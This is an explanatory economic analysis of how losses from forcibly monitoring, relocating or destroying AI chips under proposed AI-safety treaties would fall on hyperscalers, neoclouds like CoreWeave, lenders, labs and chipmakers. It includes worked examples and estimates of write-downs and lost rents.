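# Who would bear the losses if AI chips were forcibly consolidated

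## What forced consolidation would do to AI chips, and how to count the losses

Today's AI models are trained and run on specialized processors called AI chips, or accelerators. The main examples are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centers, which use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Few firms can make the chips. For both reasons, people who fear the consequences of very capable AI see chips as the part of the industry that governments could most easily control. Some of their proposals would gather the chips at sites open to inspectors, and others would move them abroad or destroy them.

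Forced consolidation is a legal requirement to place AI chips in declared, monitored sites or destroy them. The resulting losses would often fall on someone other than the company that owns the chips, because owners borrow to buy chips, rent them out and sell shares to investors. Economists use the term "incidence" for who ends up poorer once a loss has passed through contracts, debts and shareholdings. Working that out starts with identifying who pays whom.

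### The chain of payments

Most of the money comes from investors. Venture funds, sovereign wealth funds and large technology companies buy stakes in frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the most capable AI models. The labs spend much of this money, along with what their customers pay, on renting computing power from clouds. Some clouds are hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies (Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle). Others are neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out AI chips. The clouds buy the chips, and Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own most of them.

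The money goes from cloud companies to chipmakers and their suppliers. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips but does not manufacture them. According to the online notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for fabricating the most advanced logic chips. Two or three companies dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

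Money also enters the chain at other points. Banks and bondholders lend directly to clouds, and hyperscalers pay for many of their chips out of profits from advertising or software. Companies in the chain also own stakes in one another, called cross-holdings, and often a supplier holds shares in its own customer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) put the year's spending on computing clusters by the biggest US technology companies at some $670 billion, about 2 percent of US GDP, and spending on data centers worldwide at almost $1 trillion. Accountants call this kind of spending capital expenditure, or capex.

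### Three proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, has drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of AI much smarter than people, possibly for decades (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The treaty would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), and would require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would prohibit repeating that run. Companies could keep running their existing models.

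Article V of the draft prohibits connected clusters of AI chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, or some $31,000 each. MIRI chose the limit partly by working out what a hidden cluster could do. According to the notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 16 chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴.

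The treatment of chips above that line depends on the size of the facility. A large data center stays where it is and remains privately owned, but its own government and an international inspectorate monitor it. The owner of a smaller cluster may have to move the chips to a larger site and use them remotely. MIRI does not consider this very onerous, since cloud customers already work this way. Article XII reserves destroying chips for cases where a country persists in violating the treaty.

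By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and subtitled *Plan A*, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The forecasting group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, the agreement begins with a temporary worldwide halt to new training runs. The existing companies later train and sell AI again, under inspection and below a ceiling on capabilities that rises over time. Construction never stops for long, and Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates from the scenario's supplements that the world's computing capacity would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and about a hundredfold again by 2040.

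If the deal collapsed, the new capacity would make any later race far more dangerous, so Plan A puts it within the rival's reach. American companies would build in Mongolia and Chinese companies in Canada. After a collapse, China could seize the American sites and the United States the Chinese ones, and each owner would presumably destroy its chips before surrendering them. New chips would also carry kill switches that disabled them if the rival country stopped sending a code.

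Accounts of the plan differ on how many chips would go abroad. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, confines the rule to data centers built after the deal, while Forethought describes the United States putting nearly all its data centers in Mongolia. The gap would be small after a hundredfold expansion, because chips that existed before the deal would then make up only about 1 percent of the total.

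In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments track down about 98.5 percent of existing chips and relocate them to licensed data centers that the other side may audit. It is unclear whether most of these chips would have to be physically moved. A follow-up essay, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, lists what a data center would have to do: register, submit to inspections and protect itself well against cyber-attack. A modern site could presumably meet these requirements without moving its chips.

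In April 2026, the AI researcher David Krueger made the most drastic proposal, which is to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, under an international commitment that countries could check. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning the chips and decided against it. Keeping the chips preserves the safe uses of existing models, but it also means a country breaking the treaty could restart quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more.

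### Three regimes

Two of these plans treat different chips in different ways, so it is easier to count losses by chip than by plan. A chip may be monitored in place (left where it is, under inspection), relocated (moved to another site, at home or abroad), or destroyed.

An owner whose chips are monitored in place keeps the chips and the building. Inspection is cheap. Kokotajlo's group estimates that verification hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data center, or $1 billion to $10 billion on $1 trillion of yearly construction. Astral Codex Ten guesses that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. The serious loss comes from the uses the law forbids. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that frontier companies spend maybe half their computing budgets on research and training, and under MIRI's treaty most of that work would have to stop.

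Some of the idled chips could switch to inference, which means answering users' requests, and compete with the chips that already do it. Kokotajlo expects a milder rule, which would limit research and training to 20 percent of a company's computing, to have this effect, giving customers more capacity and slightly lower prices. Lower rents hurt every owner of AI chips, including owners who never trained a model, but this loss is a transfer because customers save what the owners lose. Society as a whole loses only the difference between what the training was worth and what the chips earn in their next-best use. If inspectors judge that a chip is unsafe for any use, they may insist that it stay switched off. The owner then loses almost as much as if the chip had been destroyed, keeping only the resale value of the parts and the hope of a restart.

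Relocation interrupts work that remains legal. The owner pays for dismantling, transport, insurance and installation, abandons a building with its power and cooling, and earns nothing while the machines are off. MIRI thinks that authorities could locate the large data centers in days or weeks, but that gathering the chips together could take longer because the receiving sites might first have to expand. Delay is costly because chips lose value quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of a given amount of chip computing power falls by about 30 percent a year, so after a chip has been offline for six months, equivalent new computing power costs about 16 percent less.

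The two plans would also relocate very different things. Kokotajlo's group believes that about 99 percent of the computing that matters for AI progress is in large data centers. If that is roughly right, MIRI's moving rule would affect roughly 1 percent of the world's capacity, and small owners would bear nearly all of the cost because the large data centers would stay where they are. Plan A's foreign sites are mostly unbuilt, so no working machines would have to move. But someone would have to fund the payments, jobs and share in the new AI economy that host countries receive in the scenario. A bank financing a data center in Mongolia would also probably charge more for the loan, because two governments would have arranged for its collateral to be destroyed in a crisis.

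Destroying a chip eliminates all the income it could still have earned and leaves the building and grid connection that served it idle. If the chip factories are destroyed too, the chips can't be replaced.

### Chips already owned and chips not yet ordered

Losses on the stock of chips that somebody already owns fall on the owners and their lenders, while losses on the flow of future orders fall on sellers. A single measure can hurt one group and help the other. For example, if a government destroyed every existing chip but left the factories running, cloud companies would be ruined while Nvidia would receive the largest orders in its history.

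MIRI's treaty would let the flow of new chips continue. The draft presumes approval for sales of AI chips within member countries, prohibits sales to countries outside the treaty, and takes a more cautious approach to chipmaking machines, because a factory adds to a country's capacity for many years. The notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also describe a fallback, a ban on all production of new AI chips, and its drawback, the loss of whatever those chips could have done in permitted applications. Even with sales permitted, demand could still fall, because a lab that may not train a larger model has less reason to rent more chips, and its cloud provider has less reason to order them. The flow of new chips would grow after the initial pause under Plan A and end under Krueger's proposal.

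Some future revenue is already under contract. A seller's backlog consists of contracted sales that it has not yet delivered. A buyer's purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy chips, components or computing capacity in future. The two often cover the same contract, so adding a chipmaker's backlog to its customers' commitments counts the same chips twice. Adding up revenue along the supply chain also double-counts, on a larger scale. A dollar of rent that a lab pays a cloud company is revenue for the cloud company, but most of it may then become revenue for Nvidia, and part of that may become revenue for TSMC. Profits can be added across companies without double-counting, because each firm's profit is what it keeps after paying its suppliers.

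### Three measures of one loss

Book value is what an asset cost, less the depreciation charged so far. Depreciation spreads the purchase price over the years the owner expects to use the asset. When the asset becomes worth less than its book value, the owner takes a write-down, an accounting charge that lowers the book value to what the asset is now worth. The write-down itself uses no cash, because the company spent the cash when it bought the chips.

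A chip's lost future profit is the money it would still have earned after running costs. This figure doesn't deduct the purchase price, because the owner has already spent that money.

Lost market value is the fall in a company's share price multiplied by its number of shares. Market value reflects what investors think all the company's future profits are worth, both from chips it owns and from business it has yet to win, but it also moves with interest rates and fear. The guesses about a market crash in reader comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A are about lost market value.

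The three figures can differ widely for the same company on the same day. Book value comes from audited accounts but may be out of date. Future profit is closest to the economic loss but has to be forecast. Market value is available every second but mixes stock with flow. Adding any of these figures together would count the same loss more than once.

### One server, followed through

Suppose a neocloud buys a server full of AI chips for $400,000, using $100,000 of its own money and a $300,000 loan. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out interest, tax and inflation to keep the arithmetic easy. The neocloud depreciates the server over five years, at $80,000 a year, and repays $60,000 of the loan each year. A lab rents the server for $150,000 a year. Power, space and staff cost the neocloud $50,000 a year, which leaves it $100,000. After its other costs, the lab earns $175,000 a year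 from the server, $25,000 more than the rent.

On the last day of the second year, the government destroys the server and pays nothing. The baseline throughout is no compensation, to show where losses fall first. Krueger suggests that governments could buy companies out. That would shift some of the loss to taxpayers but not eliminate it.

The server's book value on that day is $240,000, and the neocloud writes down all of it. Over its three remaining years, the server would have brought in $300,000, enough to recover the remaining $240,000 of the purchase price and leave $60,000 in profit after depreciation. The loss on the server is therefore $300,000. Adding the $240,000 write-down to this would count the unrecovered purchase price twice and overstate the loss as $540,000.

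The neocloud still owes $180,000. If it has other income, it goes on repaying, the lender loses nothing, and the neocloud's shareholders bear the full $300,000 loss. But if the borrower was a subsidiary that owned only the server, and the lender has no claim on the parent company, the subsidiary defaults. The lender then loses $180,000 and the shareholders lose $120,000.

If the destruction releases the lab from its lease, the lab loses its margin over the rent, which is $75,000 over three years. A stricter lease might require it to keep paying. The lab would then be $525,000 worse off than without the destruction, because it would forgo $175,000 a year and still owe the rent. The neocloud would be $150,000 better off, because it would collect the rent without having to run a server.

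| Terms of the contracts | Neocloud's shareholders | Lender | Lab | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neocloud repays the loan from other income | $300,000 | $0 | $75,000 | $375,000 |
| Lender can claim only the server | $120,000 | $180,000 | $75,000 | $375,000 |
| Neocloud repays the loan; lab must keep paying rent | gain of $150,000 | $0 | $525,000 | $375,000 |

Contracts determine who bears the losses without changing the total, so the terms of leases and loans affect who loses money as much as ownership of the chips does.

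The chipmaker was paid two years ago, so it loses nothing on this server. But it expected to sell the neocloud a replacement after the fifth year, at a profit of, say, $200,000. If the law forbids new chips, the chipmaker loses that profit, and the neocloud and the lab lose whatever they would have made from the replacement. These are losses on the flow of new chips and are counted separately from losses on the existing server. If new chips remain legal, the neocloud may order its replacement immediately, in which case the chipmaker gains from the destruction.

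Falls in share prices add nothing to the total. If the neocloud repays its loan, its market value should fall by about $300,000 because of the destroyed server, but this is the same loss as in the first row of the table, borne by its shareholders. If the chipmaker owns a tenth of the neocloud, $30,000 of that loss falls on the chipmaker's shareholders and $270,000 on the neocloud's other shareholders. A fall of more than $300,000 would probably mean that investors also no longer expect profits from servers the neocloud had not yet bought.

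The neocloud would lose less on the same server under the gentler regimes. If inspectors leave the server in place but forbid the lab's training work, and a new tenant pays $120,000 a year to use it for inference, the neocloud loses $30,000 a year, or $90,000 in all. If the government instead orders the server moved, the move costs $20,000, and the server sits idle for six months while the rent and running costs both stop, the neocloud loses $70,000. On these numbers, relocation becomes more expensive than the training ban once the server has been idle for a little over eight months.

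## Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta: the companies that own most of the chips

Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own most of the world's AI chips. They are in a much stronger position than the neocloud in the worked example, which owned one server and had borrowed most of its price. They make large profits from advertising, software and shopping, and would probably survive losing all their AI chips. The size of that loss depends on how many chips they have and what the chips would still have earned. The companies seldom publish either figure, so both have to be estimated.

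### How many chips they own

The most detailed public count comes from *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. By its count, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had the equivalent of around 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Google's own TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of these. Microsoft came second with roughly 3.5 million, followed by Amazon with about 2.5 million, Meta with 2.25 million and Oracle with about 1 million.

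Epoch AI puts the combined share of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter gave the share as "about two-thirds", up from about 60 percent. It used the same dataset and its headline was "over two-thirds", so the difference is probably just loose rounding. Without Oracle, which relies far more on borrowed money, the other four companies' share is about 66 percent, or roughly two-thirds.

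Epoch AI estimates each manufacturer's chip sales from its revenue and typical prices, then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia regularly discloses that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data center revenue, and analysts have estimated how that half is split. Epoch AI's *Methodology* attributes about 21 percent of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue to Microsoft, 13 percent to Meta, and 9 percent each to Amazon and Google. Epoch AI checks these shares against the companies' capex and adds 3 to 6 percent to the chip counts because hyperscalers pay less per chip. It assigns all TPUs up to 2025 to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon.

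The counts can change a lot when new information arrives. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the estimate for the Trainium2 chip fell from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March 2026 after a disclosure by Amazon. The totals also include delivered chips that were not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in use, depending on how long installation takes.

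Outside investors may own part of a data center that Epoch AI lists under a technology company, as they will at Meta's planned Hyperion site, and the chips inside may be collateral for a loan. Epoch AI's *FAQ* therefore advises against using the numbers to value companies' assets. H100-equivalents also measure computing power rather than money. Google has a quarter of the world's computing capacity but paid much less than a quarter of the total cost, because its TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs. It paid $12 billion to $13 billion for roughly 2 million TPUs in 2025, or about $6,000 each before the cost of the servers around them, while an Nvidia GPU of the current Blackwell generation costs $30,000 or more.

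### What the chips are worth on paper

Alphabet plans capex of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), with about 60 percent going to servers and the rest to data centers and networking equipment. It spent about $90 billion in 2025. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to regulators for the second quarter, shows that its operations brought in $84.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year and that it spent $80.6 billion on capex. On June 30 it held $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities and owed $98.2 billion of long-term debt. All its property and equipment, including land and offices, had a book value of $321.2 billion.

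Microsoft's capex was $41 billion in the three months to June 2026, and about two-thirds of it went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to BTW Media. Its operations brought in $45.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025, according to VectorShift. Meta's capex was $72 billion in 2025. Amazon's was the highest of any hyperscaler, but a large minority of it went on warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

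Hyperscalers do not report how much of their capex goes to AI chips, so a write-down has to be estimated from spending on servers. Suppose a government destroyed Alphabet's chips at the end of 2026. If servers account for 60 percent of Alphabet's capex, it spent $54 billion on them in 2025 and will spend $120 billion in 2026, out of total capex of $200 billion. Microsoft depreciates its servers over six years, according to Epoch AI. If Alphabet does the same, its 2025 servers will be a year and a half old on average by the end of 2026, with about $40 billion of their cost still on the books. Its 2026 servers will be six months old on average, with $110 billion left. The write-down would therefore be about $150 billion.

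Some of these servers contain no AI chips, but most of the money probably went to AI. Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so Google's 9 percent share would be $18 billion. Adding the $12 billion to $13 billion for TPUs gives about $31 billion of the $54 billion, not counting the boards, memory and racks that TPUs need. If two-thirds of server spending is for AI and the chips last only four years, the write-down would be about $90 billion. If all of it is for AI, and chips from before 2025 add another $20 billion, the write-down would be about $170 billion.

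A write-down of $90 billion to $170 billion would equal six to twelve months of Alphabet's operating cash flow, or 2.5 to 5 percent of its market value. Eastmoney's *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026) gives a share price of $293.09 after hours on October 28, 2026. With 12.23 billion shares, the company was worth about $3.6 trillion.

The same arithmetic gives a write-down of about $155 billion for Microsoft if all its short-lived assets are counted, which is about ten months of operating cash flow at its 2025 rate. The estimate for all the companies together is rougher. The biggest US technology companies are spending $670 billion on computing clusters this year, more than three times Alphabet's capex. If the ratio of their chips to their capex is the same as Alphabet's, the combined write-down would be $300 billion to $570 billion.

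Shareholders could lose much more than the write-down, because the companies could also lose future business. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) put Google Cloud's operating income for the quarter at $11.1 billion, out of $40.6 billion for the whole company. If the cloud business accounts for the same 27 percent of Alphabet's market value, it is worth nearly $1 trillion, more than six times the estimated book value of the chips. Not all of that value depends on AI chips, since Google Cloud also sells ordinary storage and software.

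### What the chips would have earned

A chip's rent is a better measure of its worth to its owner than its purchase price, but estimates of rents vary widely. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) models a 100-megawatt data center of Blackwell chips. At mid-2026 prices, it would take in nearly $200 million a month when it opened, or $2.4 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that each Blackwell needs about 2.1 kilowatts, including the equipment around it, so the site would hold about 48,000 chips. At a little under $50,000 each with networking, they would cost up to $2.4 billion. On these numbers, the first year's revenue would cover the price of the chips.

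Epoch AI used much lower rents to check its count of CoreWeave's chips in 2025. It assumed a Blackwell rents for $3 an hour and is in use 80 percent of the time. On those assumptions, the same site would take in $1 billion in its first year, or 42 percent of what the chips cost.

If a chip works for five years and its rent falls by 30 percent a year, in line with the price of computing power, it earns about 2.8 times its first-year rent over its life. That is 1.2 times its purchase price at the low rent and 2.8 times at the high rent. Running costs must be subtracted from this, but electricity costs less than 5 percent of revenue in the Carnegie model.

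On these assumptions, the servers Alphabet buys in 2025 and 2026 would bring in a further $114 billion from 2027 onward at the low rent, or $271 billion at the high rent. Both figures count every server as an AI server and value the chips Google uses itself at what a customer would have paid for them.

At the low rent, the chips are worth $114 billion, less than the $150 billion still on the books, because the accounts spread a chip's cost evenly over six years while the chip earns most of its money early. Alphabet would have had to write down part of the book value anyway, so destroying the chips would only bring that charge forward. At the high rent, the chips are worth more than their book value, and the write-down would be much smaller than the loss.

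### The money saved by not buying more chips

A ban on new chips would also save these companies a lot of money. Alphabet's free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, was only about $4 billion in the first half of 2026. If its capex reaches $200 billion for the year, it will probably exceed operating cash flow by more than $30 billion in the second half.

If a treaty let Alphabet keep running its existing chips but buy no more, Alphabet would save about $120 billion a year on servers and lose the rent those servers would have earned. The following table shows the net effect, assuming that Alphabet would otherwise have bought $120 billion of servers each January from 2027 to 2031. (Alphabet expects to spend more in 2027 than in 2026, so $120 billion is probably too low.) The last two columns show the result if the government also destroys the chips Alphabet already owns. The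 first row adds a more pessimistic case, in which a chip earns only 30 percent of its price in the first year.

| First-year rent, as a share of the chip's price | New chips banned: 2027 | New chips banned: 2027–2031 | Existing chips destroyed too: 2027 | Existing chips destroyed too: 2027–2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | gain of $84 billion | gain of $233 billion | gain of $51 billion | gain of $152 billion |
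| 42 percent | gain of $70 billion | gain of $86 billion | gain of $23 billion | loss of $28 billion |
| 100 percent | $0 | loss of $624 billion | loss of $110 billion | loss of $894 billion |

The middle row is the only case in which destroying the existing chips turns Alphabet's gain into a loss. Compared with no ban, Alphabet ends the five years with $86 billion more cash if its existing chips keep running and $28 billion less if they are destroyed. Even if they are destroyed, it has more cash in the first year, because its chip purchases have grown so fast that one year's budget for them exceeds the rent from all the chips it already owns.

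But part of the gain in that row is only timing, because chips bought in 2031 would have kept earning until 2035 and the table stops before most of that income arrives. Once all that income is counted, the ban on new chips costs Alphabet about $100 billion. A chip has to earn at least 36 percent of its price in the first year to pay for itself over five years. If chips earn less than that, buying them loses money, and a ban would make shareholders permanently richer by stopping the purchases. Investors who think AI spending is a bubble should therefore expect a ban to do these companies much less harm than investors who believe in the boom should expect.

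A ban on new chips would help the owners of existing ones. Rents fall largely because better chips keep arriving, and a ban would stop that. If rents stayed at their 2027 level until the existing chips wore out, Alphabet would earn an extra $61 billion at the low rent or $145 billion at the high one. Limits on training would reduce earnings by leaving chips idle. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger, but a treaty that banned new chips and still allowed most training would probably be quite profitable for companies that already owned many chips.

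Contracts are the main threat to these savings. By September 2026, Alphabet had $924.4 billion in purchase commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Much of this is for chips and servers, and some is for electricity and video rights. If suppliers could make Alphabet pay for goods it was not allowed to use, paying for less than a tenth of the total would wipe out the $86 billion gain. If the law canceled the contracts, the suppliers would bear that loss instead.

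Without new chips, these companies would also owe rent on many data centers that stood empty. Alphabet has promised $130.5 billion for data centers and energy under leases that have not yet begun. Early in 2026, Microsoft had promised $155 billion and Meta $104 billion under such leases for data centers, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft and Meta Add Nearly $50 Billion Each in Future Data-Center Leases*. The total for the largest cloud companies, including Oracle and Amazon, was more than $700 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's calculation from company filings in *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026).

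Alphabet has also guaranteed other companies' obligations. Rijo puts its guarantees for data centers and power equipment at $98.5 billion, more than the low estimate of Alphabet's own write-down. If a tenant defaults on a guaranteed data center lease, Alphabet can take over the building or sublet it. This protects Alphabet well if one tenant fails in a growing market, but would be worth little if a treaty had made half the industry's buildings redundant. Losses that began with smaller companies would then fall on Alphabet's shareholders.

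### What it costs to move a chip

Delays in opening data centers offer one way to estimate the cost of idle time during a move. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a 100-megawatt US data center a year late costs about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value. A three-month delay costs about $178 million.

These figures are for new data centers that open late, and they are too low for chips that are already running. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so the owner of a late project has often not yet paid for them. The income is mostly postponed, and the owner may be able to install newer chips when the site opens. An owner who unplugs a working data center has already bought the chips, and they lose value while they sit in crates. Three months of lost revenue at the same site would be about $600 million. After subtracting the savings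 on electricity, the loss is still roughly three times the cost of opening three months late.

The owner recovers some of the income lost while the chips are idle if they can stay in use past their original end date. Suppose that a chip still works for as many months as it would have without the move, but later and at lower rents. If rents fall by 30 percent a year, a chip that is idle for *t* years loses 1 − 0.7^*t* of its remaining income. That is 4 percent for six weeks, 16 percent for six months and 51 percent for two years. The loss is larger if the chip still wears out on the original date. With four years of life left, six idle months would then cost 21 percent.

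The length of the interruption depends mainly on whether the new building is ready. Companies can install chips quickly once they have power and space. Microsoft cut the time from delivery to operation by nearly half in its largest regions during its last fiscal year, and CoreWeave has installed more than 50,000 Blackwells within weeks of getting access to a site. Building the site takes far longer, typically about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and 42 months in Germany, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If a government let chips keep running until the new site had power, the move would therefore cost a fraction of what it would if they had to be unplugged first.

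These four companies would have little to move under MIRI's draft treaty. Plan A's foreign sites would be new, so the Carnegie estimates do apply to them. If building in Mongolia took a year longer than building in Texas, a company would lose about $550 million per 100 megawatts, plus any difference in construction costs.

Moving working chips would also leave buildings behind. About $116 billion of Alphabet's capex in 2025 and 2026 will have gone to data centers and networking. The networking equipment could move with the chips, but the buildings could not. Buildings lose value slowly, and Microsoft is extending the depreciation period for its data centers from 15 years to 25. An owner might find another tenant for a building with a good grid connection, but not if every other owner in the area were moving out too.

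### Meta's chips and the clouds' chips

Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon rent out many of their chips. Meta has no cloud division, as Epoch AI points out, and uses its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, run AI features in its apps and develop its own models. Its income from AI chips therefore comes mostly from advertisers.

Meta would avoid some of the losses under a ban on training because it has no customers renting its chips. A cloud company would lose rent if AI developers no longer needed its chips. Microsoft buys short-lived equipment to match the length of its customers' contracts, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, but this helps only if those customers keep paying. According to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Meta's frontier lab used the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in December 2025, or a little under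 half of what Meta owned, although the true figure could be anywhere from 600,000 to 1.6 million. Meta could mostly keep using the rest of its chips for legal work, though retraining the largest recommendation models might need approval from inspectors.

Meta also rents computing power from Google and CoreWeave. If a treaty idled the chips used by Meta's lab, Meta could move other work onto them and let those rental contracts lapse, so Google and CoreWeave would bear part of the loss from restrictions on Meta's research. Google's lab, Google DeepMind, used about 1.6 million of the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, so Google too has plenty of other uses for its chips. But Google has a backlog of $567.7 billion in contracted sales, much of which it could not deliver without working chips.

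Destroying the chips would probably hurt Meta more, relative to its size, than its chip count suggests. A cloud company rents out its chips, so lost rent is a fair measure of its loss. But a chip that picks advertisements can be worth far more to its owner than its rent, because it affects the income of a much larger business. Both Meta and Google have attributed recent growth in advertising to AI. Google's advertising, subscriptions and devices brought in $96.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a 5 percent fall would cost it about $19 billion a year. Meta has no cloud or software business of similar size to fall back on. It could return to simpler methods of choosing advertisements, but outsiders cannot estimate with much confidence how much revenue it would lose.

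### Alphabet's losses under the three regimes

Using the same assumptions about rents, the table estimates roughly how much income Alphabet would lose under each regime on the chips it owns at the end of 2026. The estimates leave out the costs of the move and of empty buildings, and any savings from buying fewer chips.

| Regime | Low rents | High rents |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored in place; rents fall by 20 percent | $23 billion | $54 billion |
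| Relocated; idle for six weeks | $5 billion | $11 billion |
| Relocated; idle for six months | $19 billion | $44 billion |
| Relocated; idle for two years | $58 billion | $138 billion |
| Destroyed | $114 billion | $271 billion |

If inspectors leave the chips in place, Alphabet's main loss comes from lower rents. The 20 percent fall in rents is an assumption, as in the earlier single-server example, and the actual fall would depend on how much training the treaty banned. Verification hardware, at the earlier estimate of 0.1 to 1 percent of construction costs, would add only $200 million to $2 billion a year to the loss. If the treaty also banned new chips, Alphabet could gain overall, provided suppliers and landlords released it from its contracts.

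A well-planned move would cost less than that fall in rents, and a badly planned one much more. The move would cost the same as the fall in rents if the chips were idle for about seven and a half months. This is true whether rents are low or high, because the same percentages apply at any level of rent.

If a government destroyed the chips but let Alphabet buy new ones, the replacement cost would limit Alphabet's loss. Computing power gets cheaper every year, so replacing its servers from 2025 and 2026 would cost about $130 billion at the end of 2026, compared with the $174 billion Alphabet will have paid for them. If rents were high, Alphabet would lose less by replacing the servers than by accepting the $271 billion loss. But Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would be ordering at the same time, and the factories could not supply them all at once. Prices would rise, and Alphabet would lose rent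 while it waited.

Nearly all of these losses would fall on shareholders. Alphabet's bonds are unsecured, meaning bondholders have a claim on the company as a whole rather than on particular chips. In June 2026 Alphabet's cash and securities were more than twice its long-term debt, so it could have replaced every server at that price and still paid its bondholders in full.

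## CoreWeave and Oracle: borrowed money and a few large customers

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has no financial cushion like Alphabet's. It had $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September 2026 (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Oracle also borrows heavily to build data centers for a few AI customers, but it has an older and very profitable software business.

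### How a neocloud works

A neocloud first signs a contract with a lab or a hyperscaler, which agrees to rent a set amount of computing power for several years. The terms are usually "take-or-pay", meaning the customer must pay whether or not it uses the chips. The neocloud then borrows against this contract, often through a delayed-draw loan, which pays out in installments as the chips arrive. It buys the chips, mostly from Nvidia, and installs them in a building that it usually leases. Once the machines work, the customer starts paying rent, which covers running costs, then interest, then loan repayments. Shareholders get whatever is left, plus anything the chips earn after the loan is paid off.

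CoreWeave has little time to repay its debt before its contracts end. Their average length was five years at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, or $14.6 billion a year. If CoreWeave kept 59 percent of that after running costs but before interest, tax and depreciation, as it did in the second quarter, it would have about $8.6 billion a year. It pays an average of 7.9 percent interest on its debt, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). At that interest rate, $8.6 billion a year for five years would repay a debt of almost $35 billion.

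CoreWeave owed $35.1 billion at the end of June, when most of the chips that earned the third-quarter revenue were probably already in place. The first round of contracts therefore brings in roughly enough to repay the loans. Shareholders' profit comes from what the chips earn afterward, or from higher rents on later contracts, so almost any interruption puts it at risk.

### How much CoreWeave could lose

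CoreWeave's second-quarter results (CoreWeave, 2026) list property and equipment, most of it GPUs and the servers around them, at a book value of $46.7 billion on June 30. Debt was 75 percent of that, as in the worked example. But book equity, meaning assets minus everything the company owed, was only $5.0 billion, well below the remaining 25 percent. Customers had paid $9.7 billion in advance, and the company had $10.1 billion of unpaid bills and accrued expenses.

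CoreWeave's book equity was therefore 11 percent of the value of its equipment. If a government destroyed that share of the equipment and paid nothing, the write-down would wipe out the equity. If chips and servers make up four-fifths of the equipment's value, destroying about 13 percent of them would have the same effect.

The margin has probably shrunk since June. CoreWeave reported capital expenditures of $14.5 billion and a net loss of $709 million for the third quarter. Unless it sold shares, it probably ended September with about $4.5 billion of equity against close to $60 billion of equipment, a ratio of less than 8 percent.

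Shareholders would lose far more than CoreWeave's book equity of about $9 a share. Investors paid $40 a share when the company went public in March 2025 because they expected profits from chips it had not yet bought.

A company can survive with negative book equity as long as it can pay its bills. At the end of June, CoreWeave had $5.5 billion of cash that it was free to spend. Running costs and interest came to about $550 million a month, not counting new equipment, so with no rent coming in, the cash would have lasted ten months. But CoreWeave also had $7.5 billion of debt to repay within a year, or about $630 million a month. Making those payments as well would have cut the ten months to a little under five. Collecting the $2.5 billion that customers already owed would have added about two months.

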